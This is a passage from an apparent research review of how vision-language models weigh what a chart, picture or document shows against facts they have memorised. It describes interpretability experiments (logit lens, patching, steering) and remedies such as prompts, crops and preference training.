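*When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026) examined transcriptions of 175 pages from the archives of Uruguay's military dictatorship. Some models replaced the names of people and countries with plausible alternatives, mostly where the original was clearly legible, or added names to lists. Although it was prompted to preserve the spelling, one model corrected the misspelling "avejas" but kept "permamentes". A wrong name is a serious error in an archive used to investigate human rights abuses. The study doesn't count these substitutions, so it can't show how common they are.

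Product codes present a different problem because a model has no familiar word to substitute for them. Lee, Ak and colleagues asked for the ten-character codes in 150 real documents. Five vision-language models that worked directly from the images had a median score of 68.6%, on a scale that penalises both missed and wrongly reported codes. Seven systems that first transcribed the page and then passed the text to Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a median of 93.5%. The comparison favours the second group because Claude is a much stronger model than the small ones in the first and may have been better at finding the codes.

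None of these documents had altered amounts, names or dates, so the errors don't show how often a model replaces a value it can read with one it expects. FaithC4 altered its documents but left out anything that contained a digit. *Read Before You Use* (2026) has the closest test. It changes important text inside images that an AI agent has stored as memories, then asks the same question again. The images are not invoices or medical records, but the same method would work on those.

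A prescription could show 5,000 mg of paracetamol in clear print instead of the usual 500 mg or 1,000 mg. A model that reported 500 mg would hide an error that a pharmacist needs to see. A second version with a meaningless drug name would help show whether the model could read the number. On an invoice, the expected value might come from the page itself. If three items at 40.00 each had a printed total of 210.00, a model that gave the total as 120.00 would probably have calculated it instead of reading it.

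Tests that blur or hide text measure whether a model leaves out letters it cannot see, which is different from copying altered text that is legible. In *Seeing is Believing?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) degraded parts of identity cards, invoices and prescriptions. Under their scheme, a model should transcribe letters that a person could still recognise and leave a gap for the rest. If the "t" and the "i" of "Beautiful" are completely hidden, a model that writes the whole word has guessed, even though the guess is right. When altered text is legible, the model should copy it as it appears. A model that learned to leave gaps for hidden letters might still turn "phyiscist" into "physicist".

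## How recalled and displayed answers compete inside the model

If a page gives Marie Curie's birth year as 1876 and a model answers "1867", the answer alone doesn't show whether the printed year had any influence inside the model. With open models, researchers can examine the numbers the network computes before answering, and change some of them to see whether the answer changes. Most of this work uses pictures of objects, people and buildings, so applying the findings to charts takes some inference.

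### What researchers measure

A model represents each text or image token as a vector, which it updates layer by layer. Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector separately. Research on text-only models suggests that MLPs supply many of the stored facts. The last token's vector in the final layer determines the first token of the answer.

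To see which answer is ahead partway through, researchers apply the model's final decoding step to an earlier layer. They call this the logit lens, or early decoding. For the last token's vector h at layer l, it gives

scores at layer l = W · norm(h).

Here norm is the model's final rescaling step, and W is the matrix that turns a vector into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability. For the edited mountain chart, a researcher could compare the logits for "K2" and "Everest" after every layer. The comparison is approximate because the model is trained to apply norm and W only to the final layer's output.

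Researchers also train probes, which are small classifiers that predict something, such as which bar is taller, from a layer's vectors. If a probe succeeds, the vectors contain that information, but the model may not use it.

Neither tool shows what causes the answer. For that, researchers change the computation itself:

- **Activation patching** copies internal values from one run of the model into another. If the answer changes to match the first run, those values are enough to produce the change.
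- **Ablation** switches a component off, which tests whether the model needs it.
- **Steering** adds a chosen vector to the model's own vectors to push the answer in one direction.

Researchers often score a patch by how far it moves the model from one answer towards the other. Let m be the logit for "Everest" minus the logit for "K2". In an invented example, m is +3 when the question is which mountain is usually taller and −1 when it is which is taller on the chart. Copying one attention head's output from the first run into the second raises m from −1 to +1. The restoration score is

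R = (m_patched − m_target) / (m_source − m_target) = (1 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.5,

so this one head is enough to produce half of the difference.

### Blue strawberries and giant flies

Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *Pixels Versus Priors*, edited pictures of familiar objects so that the objects had the wrong colour (575 pictures) or the wrong relative size (877). A strawberry might be blue, or smaller than a fly. The displayed answer is correct for "What color is this strawberry?", and the recalled answer is correct for "What color are most strawberries?" The table shows accuracy for three models with about 7 billion parameters.

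| Model and attribute | "This", original | "This", altered | "Most", original | "Most", altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next, colour | 82.1% | 81.7% | 84.2% | 37.9% |
| LLaVA-Next, size | 89.9% | 82.2% | 89.5% | 32.2% |
| Qwen2-VL, colour | 85.2% | 83.7% | 87.1% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2-VL, size | 98.2% | 94.0% | 96.6% | 23.2% |
| Janus-Pro, colour | 86.8% | 82.6% | 84.5% | 43.3% |

The models were good at reporting what an altered picture showed, but they had trouble ignoring it when they needed to answer from memory. The recalled answer is correct in the last column, so the errors there are the reverse of an override, with the displayed answer replacing the recalled one.

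Golovanevsky and colleagues then used the logit lens on the "most" questions with altered pictures. In LLaVA-Next, the usual colour gained probability in the middle and later layers before the displayed colour overtook it near the end. They describe a general pattern in which models start from memory and shift to the image, but it fits LLaVA-Next much better than Qwen2-VL or Janus-Pro. The leading answer changed in 57–58% of LLaVA-Next's examples, compared with 23–25% of Qwen2-VL's. For Janus-Pro, it changed in 34% of examples on size and only 11% on colour.

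### Steering towards the image or towards memory

To build a steering vector, Golovanevsky and colleagues ran each model twice on the same altered picture, once with each question, and averaged the difference at each layer:

s = average of [h("this") − h("most")].

Adding s to the last token's vector over several layers pushes the model towards the image, and subtracting s pushes it towards memory. The researchers tested this only on inputs the model had got wrong. The table shows how often steering produced the intended answer, with the most effective layers in brackets.

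| Model | To image, colour | To image, size | To memory, colour | To memory, size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next | 89.9% (16–19) | 66.9% (10–18) | 57.2% (11–18) | 27.6% (14–23) |
| Qwen2-VL | 93.6% (18–21) | 85.5% (17–24) | 56.8% (17–22) | 52.4% (11–22) |
| Janus-Pro | 94.0% (17–20) | 71.4% (15–18) | 46.3% (16–19) | 45.2% (17–21) |

Steering towards the image worked 92.5% of the time on average for colour and 74.6% for size. This is strong evidence that the middle and later layers can change which source the model uses. But s is the difference between two questions, so it may work by making the model treat "most strawberries" as "this strawberry". That would be useful for controlling a model, but it would be weaker evidence of how a model settles a conflict when the question stays the same. The formula also averages over the test pictures, which may inflate these success rates.

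Steering did much less in a stricter test. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, built their vector from the difference between altered and ordinary pictures, then applied it to 293 new pictures, including those the model already got right. Accuracy rose by 1.4 to 3.4 percentage points in three models, and by at most 3.8 points with a more selective method. With the simpler method, InternVL2 corrected 16 of its roughly 48 wrong answers but got 6 wrong that it had previously answered correctly.

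### A wolf howling at the sun

In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) showed models pictures of strange scenes and asked them to finish a sentence. One picture shows a wolf howling at the sun, and the sentence is "The wolf is howling at the". Without the picture, LLaVA-NeXT gave "moon" a probability of 78% and Gemma 3 (12 billion parameters) gave it 100%. With the picture, "moon" fell to 17% in LLaVA-NeXT and 0.02% in Gemma 3, while "sun" rose to 26% and 44%.

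The researchers removed examples in which a model already preferred the unusual word without the picture, which left 436 for LLaVA-NeXT and 432 for Gemma 3. With the picture, LLaVA-NeXT preferred the familiar word in only 27% of the remaining examples and Gemma 3 in 24%. The size of this drop from 100% partly reflects the experiment's setup, since the unusual word was whichever candidate the model rated most likely with the picture.

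Ortu and colleagues applied the logit lens to individual attention heads in LLaVA-NeXT, which has 1,024, and Gemma 3, which has 768. In each model, they picked the 20 heads that most favoured the familiar word and the 20 that most favoured the displayed one. Most of these heads were in the last layers. In LLaVA-NeXT, the heads that favoured the displayed word gave 61% of their attention to the image, compared with 29% for the other group and 22% for the average head. The MLPs tended to favour the familiar word.

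Ortu and colleagues then made the heads that favoured the displayed word attend less to the image, and the heads that favoured the familiar word attend more to the text. With this change, the familiar word won 74% of the time in LLaVA-NeXT, while the opposite change lowered its share to 16%. In Gemma 3, the first change raised the familiar word's share to 83%, from a baseline that the paper gives as 18% in one place and 24% in another. Changing 100 random heads had little effect.

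Suppressing the image-favouring heads didn't reduce accuracy on simple yes/no questions about ordinary pictures. Ortu and colleagues conclude that the model uses these heads specifically for conflicts. Alternatively, other heads may be able to do the same work when the picture agrees with expectations.

Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, tested whether models need such heads. They showed the recoloured objects to five models of 3 to 10 billion parameters and asked what colour each object usually is and what colour it is in the picture. They kept only examples in which a model answered both questions correctly, then switched off the 8 to 24 heads per model that most influenced which of the two colours it gave. This changed 68–96% of the answers about the usual colour to the displayed colour, but only 0.8–7.5% of the answers about the colour in the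 picture changed.

Lietzow and colleagues conclude that models follow the image by default and need a few heads to bring in memory. But they found those heads by comparing two questions, so some may carry the instruction ("usually") rather than the remembered colour. When they chose heads by comparing two pictures, switching those heads off changed 1.8–40.6% of the displayed answers. In at least some models, the image pathway is therefore less robust than the first result suggests.

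### Colours and counts that the model encodes but doesn't report

Misreading is an unlikely explanation for most errors like calling a blue banana yellow. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tested for it in ten models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Their probes could identify the displayed colour a tenth of the way through the layers (scoring above 0.86, where 0.5 is chance), and the probes' confidence was about the same whether the model went on to answer correctly or not.

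In their patching experiment, they took the vectors for every token from a run with the ordinary yellow banana and inserted them into the run with the blue one. The answer switched to the usual colour in 60–84% of cases, and the image tokens accounted for nearly all of the effect. This confirms only that the image tokens carry the colour. Inserting the vectors amounts to swapping in the ordinary picture partway through, so the new answer "yellow" isn't evidence of recall.

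Counting gives the clearest internal evidence that a recalled answer can override a displayed one. Zhou and colleagues examined cases in which two Qwen models gave the familiar count for an altered picture, such as two legs for a three-legged ostrich. In 49.8% of these cases for the 3-billion-parameter model and 62.5% for the 7-billion-parameter model, a probe at some middle layer gave the displayed count a probability above 50%. The familiar count replaced it in later layers. LLaVA-Next's colour answers shifted in the opposite direction, from the remembered colour to the displayed one, so the two sources do not appear in a fixed order. The measurement tools may explain part of the difference, because a probe can detect information before the model has converted it into a likely next word.

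### The same building by name or by picture

Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, stated a false fact in text, then either named its subject or showed a photograph of it. A model might read that the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo, then have to say where the tower is when given its name or its photograph. The photographs were genuine, so only the text contradicted what the model knew. They kept only cases in which the model could identify the subject and knew the true fact.

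The table shows how often seven models gave the recalled answer, first with a name and then with a picture.

| Model | Celebrity's occupation | Building's country | Artwork's artist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 10% → 25% | 2% → 83% | 6% → 37% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 12% → 13% | 4% → 3% | 13% → 7% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 49% → 77% | 89% → 99% | 26% → 75% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 60% → 75% | 91% → 98% | 37% → 85% |
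| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 26% → 61% | 22% → 35% | 4% → 52% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 43% → 60% | 81% → 83% | 24% → 64% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 14% → 22% | 35% → 56% | 15% → 24% |

Six of the seven models relied more on memory when they received a picture, while Gemma 3 27B showed little difference or the reverse. These results are for the three relations with the largest gaps. For others, such as birth year, the gap was usually small.

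Paraselli and colleagues explain the gap by timing. In their account, early MLPs add stored facts to the vectors for the subject. If the subject is a name, attention can connect it to the false statement early enough to suppress this step. The model takes more layers to work out whom or what a photograph shows, so the suppression comes too late. They tested the account on the smaller model from each family:

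1. They switched off MLPs at the subject's tokens, five layers at a time. Reliance on memory fell much more for pictures than for names.
2. They stopped the subject's tokens from attending to the false statement. For names, the model shifted strongly towards memory, and putting the MLPs' normal outputs back largely reversed the shift. For pictures, neither change did much.
3. They copied a picture's vectors from a late layer back into the first layer, so that the model began with a subject it had already identified. Recalled answers fell to near the level for names.

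The second experiment is the most informative because it links the false statement to the MLPs as well as to the answer. Together, the three experiments make a good case for the timing account in these models, but they don't explain why Gemma 3 27B has no such gap. Slow image processing may not be universal either. *Process then Retrieve* (2026), a study of several models' internal timing, found that image vectors from the early layers of a 10-billion-parameter PaliGemma model worked about as well in its final layers as those from the middle layers.

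### Why images win in some studies and memory in others

Paraselli and colleagues found that pictures make models more likely to answer from memory, but they put the false information in a sentence, and the picture only helped the model recall the truth. This explains part of the contradiction, because their result is compatible with the finding that models usually report a blue strawberry in a picture as blue.

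The questions also differed. The displayed answer is correct for "What color is this strawberry?", and the recalled one is correct for a question about "most strawberries". For an unfinished sentence about a wolf, it's unclear which answer is wanted. In a sample prompt, Paraselli and colleagues tell the model to use both "the context information and your knowledge", so the recalled answer isn't clearly a mistake there.

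How easily the model can read the altered detail also seems to matter, since a blue strawberry is blue all over but an extra leg is only a small part of a picture. *CounterCount* (2026) tested 16 models on pictures with altered numbers of parts and found that accuracy fell from 91.6% on ordinary pictures to 49.5% on altered ones, with most errors giving the usual number. People scored near the maximum. *When Modalities Conflict* (2025) offers a possible explanation. When an image and a text conflicted, models followed the text less often as it became harder relative to the image. If memory competes with images in the same way, models should give the remembered answer more often for counts than for colours.

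How strongly a model remembers a fact is harder to compare, because most studies check only whether the model knows it. A model can evidently know a fact and still rarely answer with it. The models Paraselli and colleagues tested knew every fact that remained in the test, but they gave the recalled birth year at most 7% of the time and the recalled occupation up to 77% of the time.

The answer format also affects the results. Ortu and colleagues compared only two words, "moon" and "sun". Once LLaVA-NeXT had the picture, it assigned them a combined probability of only 43%, so a short free answer could have been something else.

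### What carries over to charts

Answering a question about a chart takes more steps than naming a colour, because the model also has to match labels to bars and compare values. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) suggests that information takes different routes for different steps. When a model named an object, the information moved directly from the image tokens to the last token. When it judged how objects were arranged, the information first moved to the text tokens in the middle layers. The heads that determine a model's answer about a strawberry's colour may therefore have little effect on its answer about the order of two bars.

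Results on model size are also mixed. Qwen2-VL favoured the displayed colour in 75% of cases at 7 billion parameters and 96% at 72 billion, but larger Qwen3-VL models showed no such advantage over smaller ones on edited charts.

Niu and colleagues traced how two open models read their bar charts with meaningless names. Patching the small region around the top of a changed bar restored most of the original preference (scores of 0.78 and 0.94), while patching the bar's unchanged body restored much less (0.33 and 0.49). By the middle layers, some of the information from the legend had passed through the series name in the question. The models could also combine a bar's height from one chart with the axis from another, and favoured the resulting value in 90.8% and 99.6% of cases. A remembered height would have to override these parts of the computation, but the study covers only charts that both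 models read correctly and that do not contradict world knowledge.

*Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues, 2025) tests models on scatter plots of coloured shapes at random positions. The models have no facts to recall about these positions, so their errors are misreadings. Probes recovered every position perfectly from the image encoders of three models, yet two of the models listed only about 20% of the coordinates correctly on crowded plots. Supplying the right coordinates improved their answers to basic questions. Tartaglini and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to the handoff from the encoder to the language model.

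This affects how to interpret the studies of colour, because the right value can be present inside a model and still not reach the answer, even when the model has no competing answer in memory. A probe that finds K2's displayed height in the image encoder would not prove that a model answering "Everest" had overridden that height with a recalled answer.

The timing account predicts, more specifically, that models will rely more on memory when the question names something in text but the contradicting evidence depends on an image. Paraselli and colleagues tested a case like this by keeping the name in the question but replacing it with a picture in the false statement, as in "The entity pictured is located in Tokyo". All three models then relied more on memory. A chart question about Everest is similar, because the name is in the text but the contradicting height is in the image. The model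 could retrieve the familiar height before it has matched the bars to their labels. However, most of the models that received false passages as text and as images followed the images at least slightly more often, which the account doesn't obviously predict.

The FaithC4 study of misspelt words examined the internals of a model reading rendered text, but a misspelling is a different kind of conflict from a false value. A direct test could use the edited mountain chart twice, once with the mountains' names and once with neutral labels. Researchers would first check that the language model's later layers encode the displayed order of heights in both versions. They could then patch the label vectors from the neutral version into the named one. If the answer changed from "Everest" to the taller bar while the encoded heights stayed the same, that would be strong evidence that recall had overridden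 the displayed values.

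## Whether instructions, reasoning, tools and training help

A remedy could raise a model's score on edited charts by helping it read them more accurately or by making it rely on the chart rather than its memory when the two conflict. The score alone doesn't show which happened.

Comparing scores on edited and ordinary charts doesn't show whether a remedy improved the model's reading or changed its preference between chart and memory. Better reading, like a changed preference, can raise scores mainly on edited charts, because the model can already answer many questions about ordinary charts correctly from memory. Suppose a model can answer 90% of those questions correctly from memory, and answers from memory instead of the chart for 20% of the charts it can read. If it learns to read a further tenth of the charts, the formulas used earlier for VLAT and reVLAT imply a gain of 1 point on ordinary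 charts and 8 points on edited ones. Anonymised charts would distinguish the two explanations, since better reading should raise scores on them and a changed preference shouldn't.

### Instructions to trust the chart or the facts

Lee and colleagues reran CVLAT's 48 questions with two new prompts. In the "chart prompt", they told models to treat the chart as true even where it contradicted known facts. In the "facts prompt", they told models to rely on known facts if the chart contradicted them. The table shows each model's reliance index, which runs from −1 (only recalled answers) to +1 (only displayed answers).

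| Pattern | Model | Facts prompt | Original prompt | Chart prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved both ways | Claude Opus 4.7 | −0.497 | +0.669 | +0.910 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −0.687 | +0.325 | +0.711 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.354 | +0.310 | +0.405 |
| | Gemma 4 26B | −0.081 | +0.208 | +0.548 |
| | Gemma 4 31B | −0.268 | +0.172 | +0.784 |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.055 | +0.120 | +0.297 |
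| Moved only towards facts | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.839 | +0.892 | +0.920 |
| | GPT-5.5 | −0.537 | +0.247 | +0.185 |
| Moved only towards the chart | Qwen3-VL-8B | +0.107 | +0.048 | +0.326 |
| | Llama 4 Maverick | −0.107 | −0.106 | +0.234 |
| | Grok 4.3 | −0.263 | −0.293 | −0.127 |
| | Llama 4 Scout | −0.524 | −0.339 | +0.077 |
| | Grok 4.20 | −0.473 | −0.594 | −0.262 |
| Moved towards the chart with both prompts | Qwen3-VL-235B | −0.036 | −0.358 | +0.375 |
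| | Qwen3-VL-32B | +0.264 | −0.496 | +0.600 |

The chart prompt moved 12 of the 15 models towards the chart by a statistically significant amount. The exceptions were Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had almost no room to improve, Claude Haiku 4.5, whose changes were not significant in either direction, and GPT-5.5. Gemma 4 31B moved a long way towards the chart, so many of its recalled answers to the original prompt may have come from uncertainty about which source to use. Even with the chart prompt, both Groks still favoured the recalled answer.

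GPT-5.5's result is harder to explain, because its answers had plenty of room to move towards the chart. On a question comparing the quarterly revenues of IBM and Facebook, GPT-5.5 always read the anonymised version correctly. It gave the displayed answer 97% of the time with the original prompt, but only 29% with the chart prompt. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that a model can read a chart well and still not rely on it, but a single question is weak evidence for that. If GPT-5.5 gave the recalled answer whenever it didn't give the displayed one, this question would account for nearly half of the model's small overall decline.

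For Claude Opus 4.7, the prompts almost certainly changed which source the model relied on. It already read the anonymised charts well, and nothing in the facts prompt should have made it read them worse. The cause is less clear for models that read poorly. The published trial counts imply that Lee and colleagues ran the anonymised charts only once, so we can't tell whether the new prompts also affected reading.

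### Why two Qwen models followed the chart with both prompts

Qwen3-VL-32B moved from −0.496 to +0.600 with the chart prompt, but it also moved to +0.264 with the facts prompt. Lee and colleagues attribute this second, unexpected increase to longer answers. The model's median answer grew from 7 tokens with the original prompt to 212 with the facts prompt, and the 235-billion-parameter version's grew from 3 to 136. The longer answers typically began by describing the chart. On a question about GDP, for example, the 32-billion-parameter model had previously replied with only a letter, but with the facts prompt it first wrote out values from the chart, which then became part of the text from which it generated its answer.

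Lee and colleagues call this evidence suggestive and acknowledge two confounds. The facts prompt applies only if there is a contradiction, so a model has to inspect the chart to follow it, whereas the chart prompt applies unconditionally. The models may also not have known some of the facts, in which case they could only have used the chart.

Better reading probably contributed too. When Lee and colleagues asked models to describe the chart and explain their answers, Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy on reVLAT's random data rose from 54.5% to 79.2%. Better reading is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because CVLAT's anonymised charts had already shown that this model often overrode what it could read. Describing the chart therefore seems to have reduced override as well.

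### Warnings and worked examples

A milder instruction is to warn the model that an image may be unusual. *CounterCount* warned 16 models that some pictures were altered and told them to count only what they saw. Average accuracy rose by 4.3 points, to 53.8%, on pictures where the number of parts had been changed, and changed little on ordinary pictures. People scored about 98% with or without the warning. The warning adds no visual detail, so it probably made models rely less on memory or look more carefully. Warnings can also reduce accuracy. FaithC4's prompt about typos made Qwen3-VL-4B less accurate on clean pages.

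Worked examples may help large models more than small ones. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports that a 32-billion-parameter model given 16 examples in the prompt gained 15.1 points on counterfactual images and lost 1.6 on real ones. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters gained less, and on one task the 8-billion model did worse with examples than without. Shuffling the answers in the examples made little difference to the small models, so they may have learned mainly what format to use.

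The paper takes the larger gain on counterfactual images as evidence that examples help models override what they learned in training. But better reading would also help mainly on those images, as the calculation at the start of this section shows. The small loss on real images fits the paper's explanation somewhat better, because better reading alone shouldn't lower accuracy there.

### Extended reasoning

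CVLAT can't show whether extended reasoning helps, because the models ran with little or none. The closest evidence from charts comes from the prompt to describe and explain, which raised accuracy on reVLAT for 12 of the 15 models. Grok 4.20 improved from 37.7% to 70.8%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 79.6% to 73.2%. These scores can't distinguish better chart reading from less frequent override by prior knowledge.

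Extended reasoning has helped only a little on altered pictures. *CounterCount* tested it in four models, allowing up to 16,384 tokens per answer. Average accuracy rose by 3.8 points on multiple-choice questions and 4.6 on open-ended ones, about as much as it did with the short warning across all 16 models.

Reasoning can also lead a model to override what it sees with what it knows. *Once Correct, Still Wrong* (2026) describes three cases in which a model was right when it answered before explaining, but wrong when it reasoned first. In one, it correctly recognised star anise in a picture of biryani, then dismissed it because of what it knew about regional cuisine. The model had perceived the relevant detail both times, so reasoning changed which answer it preferred without changing what it saw.

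Long reasoning may also make reading worse. Tian, Zou and colleagues (*More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, 2025) found that as models reasoned for longer, they could start to disregard the image and then fail on basic visual questions. They propose a training method that steers the reasoning back to the image. But on *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean-language benchmark covering many academic subjects, Qwen3-VL-32B performed about equally well with and without extended reasoning on most types of image, which suggests that reasoning didn't consistently help it extract visual information.

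The content of the reasoning may matter more than its length. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), answers were right 87.8% of the time when the model's claims about the image were accurate, and 26.9% of the time when they weren't. Merely referring to the image made almost no difference on two of the three benchmarks. Easy images may explain part of the gap, because they make both accurate claims and right answers more likely. Even so, these figures are a reason to check the values a model extracts from a chart.

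### Crops and enlarged views

Some AI agents can crop or enlarge part of an image before they answer. *Seeing What Is Actually There* tests whether such views help models report what is in an edited picture. Its benchmark, PriVE-Bench, has 1,469 edited images of five kinds: objects with a part missing, objects with unusual numbers of parts, altered logos, everyday objects with altered features, and brain scans in which the tumour region comes from a different type of scan. An extension, PriVE-Tools, adds crops, enlarged panels, boxes or outlines that show the relevant region. None of the images are charts, tables or documents.

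The table shows results for the edited pictures alone, then the change after researchers added an enlarged panel. A "prior-following error" is an answer that would be right for an ordinary picture, so it counts as a recalled answer.

| Model | Accuracy, original pictures | Accuracy, edited pictures | Prior-following errors | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in errors (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
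| GPT-5 | 78.3% | 46.7% | 51.3% | +4.2 | −4.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.7% | 46.6% | 51.0% | +11.8 | −10.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 81.3% | 31.6% | 66.2% | −1.4 | +1.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 83.7% | 40.3% | 58.8% | −2.8 | +3.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 79.8% | 27.5% | 68.6% | +0.5 | −5.8 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 73.1% | 37.5% | 59.7% | −8.3 | −1.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 60.9% | 39.7% | 53.9% | −5.2 | +6.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2% | 30.5% | 61.1% | −0.7 | +2.8 |

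The enlarged panel raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 46.6% to about 58% and reduced its prior-following errors to about 40%. Five of the six open models became less accurate. InternVL3.5-8B made noticeably fewer prior-following errors, but most of the answers that had followed the prior became ambiguous or irrelevant instead of correct.

The benefit also depended on the type of image. Averaged over the eight models, crops raised accuracy by 4.4 points on everyday objects, and enlarged panels raised it by 5.3 points on brain scans. Neither helped with missing parts, counting or logos. Showing the original picture beside the edited one helped seven of the eight models, by up to 11.4 points. However, someone reading a new document rarely has an unaltered copy to compare it with.

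These tests were easier than normal use in one way, because researchers placed the crops and panels around regions they already knew to be relevant, whereas an agent would have to find those regions itself. But the prompts also reminded models of the familiar fact before each question, which probably made them more likely to answer with that fact instead of what the image showed.

An enlarged panel should mainly improve reading, while a crop may also weaken recall because it hides much of the familiar object. *CounterCount* has some evidence that hiding the object weakens recall. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points, although those parts looked no clearer. Increasing 14 open models' attention to the same parts added 3.3 points. This last figure is optimistic because the researchers marked the parts by hand and chose the best settings for each model.

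Cropping is less suitable for many chart questions, because a bar means little without its label and axis. Hiding the names may work better, as CVLAT's anonymised charts suggest. A tool could replace the names with neutral labels before the model reads the chart, then restore them afterwards. Lee and colleagues used anonymised charts only as a control, so their results don't show how well this would work in practice.

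### Correcting scene text without retraining

Liu, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *When Semantics Mislead Vision*, studied scene text, which means words on signs, packaging and other objects in photographs. When they changed "PULL" to "PULLa", models still read it as "PULL". Their remedy adjusts a model's internal processing and needs no further training:

1. It looks for text in the parts of the image that receive the most attention from the question, and discards parts whose attention pattern hardly changes between the first and last layers.
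2. It finds the layer that gives the most attention to the remaining parts.
3. It mixes that layer's output with the final layer's, in proportions of 10% and 90%, before the model produces its answer.

They tested this on 1,730 examples that include isolated numbers, incomplete words and rare words. On a score out of 100 that penalises both missed and wrongly reported text, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL improved from 48.3 to 53.8, Mini-Monkey from 46.5 to 50.6 and LLaVA-NeXT from 27.9 to 28.5. People scored 96.8. Scores on six ordinary benchmarks mostly rose slightly, and the only drop was 0.1 points.

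Retraining Mini-Monkey on misleading questions and answers helped less. It raised the model's score on the new test by 1.0 point but lowered its scores on two ordinary benchmarks by 0.4 and 0.3 points. A prompt to focus on the text before answering added 0.3 points.

Liu and colleagues found that layers with more attention on the text were less likely to favour the wrong word. Mixing in such a layer may therefore help the model report letters it has already read, which would reduce silent correction. But many of the test images have partly hidden or faint text, and accuracy also rose on ordinary signs, so the method probably improves reading too.

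### Training on pairs of charts

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning More from Less*, trained models on pairs of similar charts that give different answers to the same question. GPT-5 edited the code behind 10,000 synthetic charts, changing only what was needed to alter the answer. The researchers kept the 4,000 pairs that looked least alike, because very subtle differences made the training less effective.

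They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one output over another. Let I be the original chart and A its correct answer, and let I′ and A′ be the edited chart and its answer. For a question q, define

s(a, i) = log π(a | i, q) − log π_ref(a | i, q),

where π is the model in training and π_ref is the model before training. This score rises as training makes answer a more likely for chart i. The training minimises

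L = −log σ(β[s(A, I) − s(A′, I)]) − log σ(β[s(A, I) − s(A, I′)]).

Here σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. The term with A′ trains the model to prefer the original chart's answer when it sees the original chart, and the term with I′ trains it to treat that answer as less likely when it sees the edited chart. With the mountain charts, the I′ term would make "Everest" less likely once K2's bar is taller.

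The table shows accuracy before and after training on three of the five benchmarks.

| Model | CharXiv | ChartQA | ECDBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 68.00% → 72.84% | 86.88% → 87.16% | 40.97% → 52.08% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 61.36% → 68.94% | 83.04% → 87.00% | 38.19% → 51.76% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.62% → 75.36% | 85.44% → 85.24% | 56.74% → 56.38% |

The training clearly improved chart reading, with only slight losses for Qwen3-VL-8B on two benchmarks. The contrast between charts mattered, because Qwen2.5-VL reached only 65.08% on CharXiv after ordinary training on the same 8,000 charts. Bao and colleagues left the image encoder and connector unchanged, so the improvement must come from how the language model uses the visual information it receives.

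These results don't show that the models became more likely to follow a chart that contradicts known facts. All five benchmarks use ordinary charts, and the synthetic training charts probably contained few familiar facts. The same method could use edited charts about mountains or planets, but evaluating it would require a test such as CVLAT as well as the ordinary benchmarks.

Other training results come closer to measuring preference, though not on charts. *From Illusion to Intention* (2025) reports that a model trained to inspect the image as it reasons gained 8.7 points on VLind, a test of reliance on language priors, though part of that gain could come from reading the image more accurately. In DisentQA, training on altered passages made a model more likely to follow them. The passages were plain text, so most of that gain probably came from a changed preference rather than better reading.

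## When following the page is right, and what this means for agents

The researchers behind CVLAT, ContraTable and most of the other tests mark the displayed answer as correct. This makes sense if the question is about the page, if the page is a better source than the model's memory, and if the user needs nothing beyond the displayed value. Those premises hold in some cases and fail in others:

| Case | Answer according to the page | Answer true in the world |
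|---|---|---|
| "According to this chart, which is taller?", with the heights of K2 and Everest swapped | K2 | Everest |
| "Which is taller?", with the same chart | K2 | Everest |
| A dashboard gives a software price of $30, up from $20 in the model's training data | $30 | $30 |
| A report gives K2's height as 8,116 metres, a typing error for 8,611 | 8,116 metres | 8,611 metres |

### What the question is about

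The wording of a question can determine whether a model should answer from the page or from memory. If the question says "according to this chart", "Everest" is a wrong answer when the chart shows otherwise, whatever the model has learned about mountains. Lietzow and colleagues used the word "usually" when they asked about recoloured objects, so the remembered colour was the right answer.

Like CVLAT's question about the planets, "Which is taller?" could be about the chart or about the real world. People who supply a chart generally want an answer from it, as CVLAT's human participants mostly assumed. But "K2" would mislead a pupil who found the chart online and wants to know the facts, so a model that answers "Everest" has not clearly made a mistake, even if it read the chart perfectly.

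### When the page and the model's memory disagree

The main argument for following the page is that it often holds information no model could have learned. Wang and Liu point out that the values in a table may be private, local, recently updated or hypothetical. For example, a planner might enter a price that nobody charges yet in a what-if analysis, and a model that replaced it with the real price would spoil the analysis. In the dashboard case, the displayed answer of $30 is also the true one.

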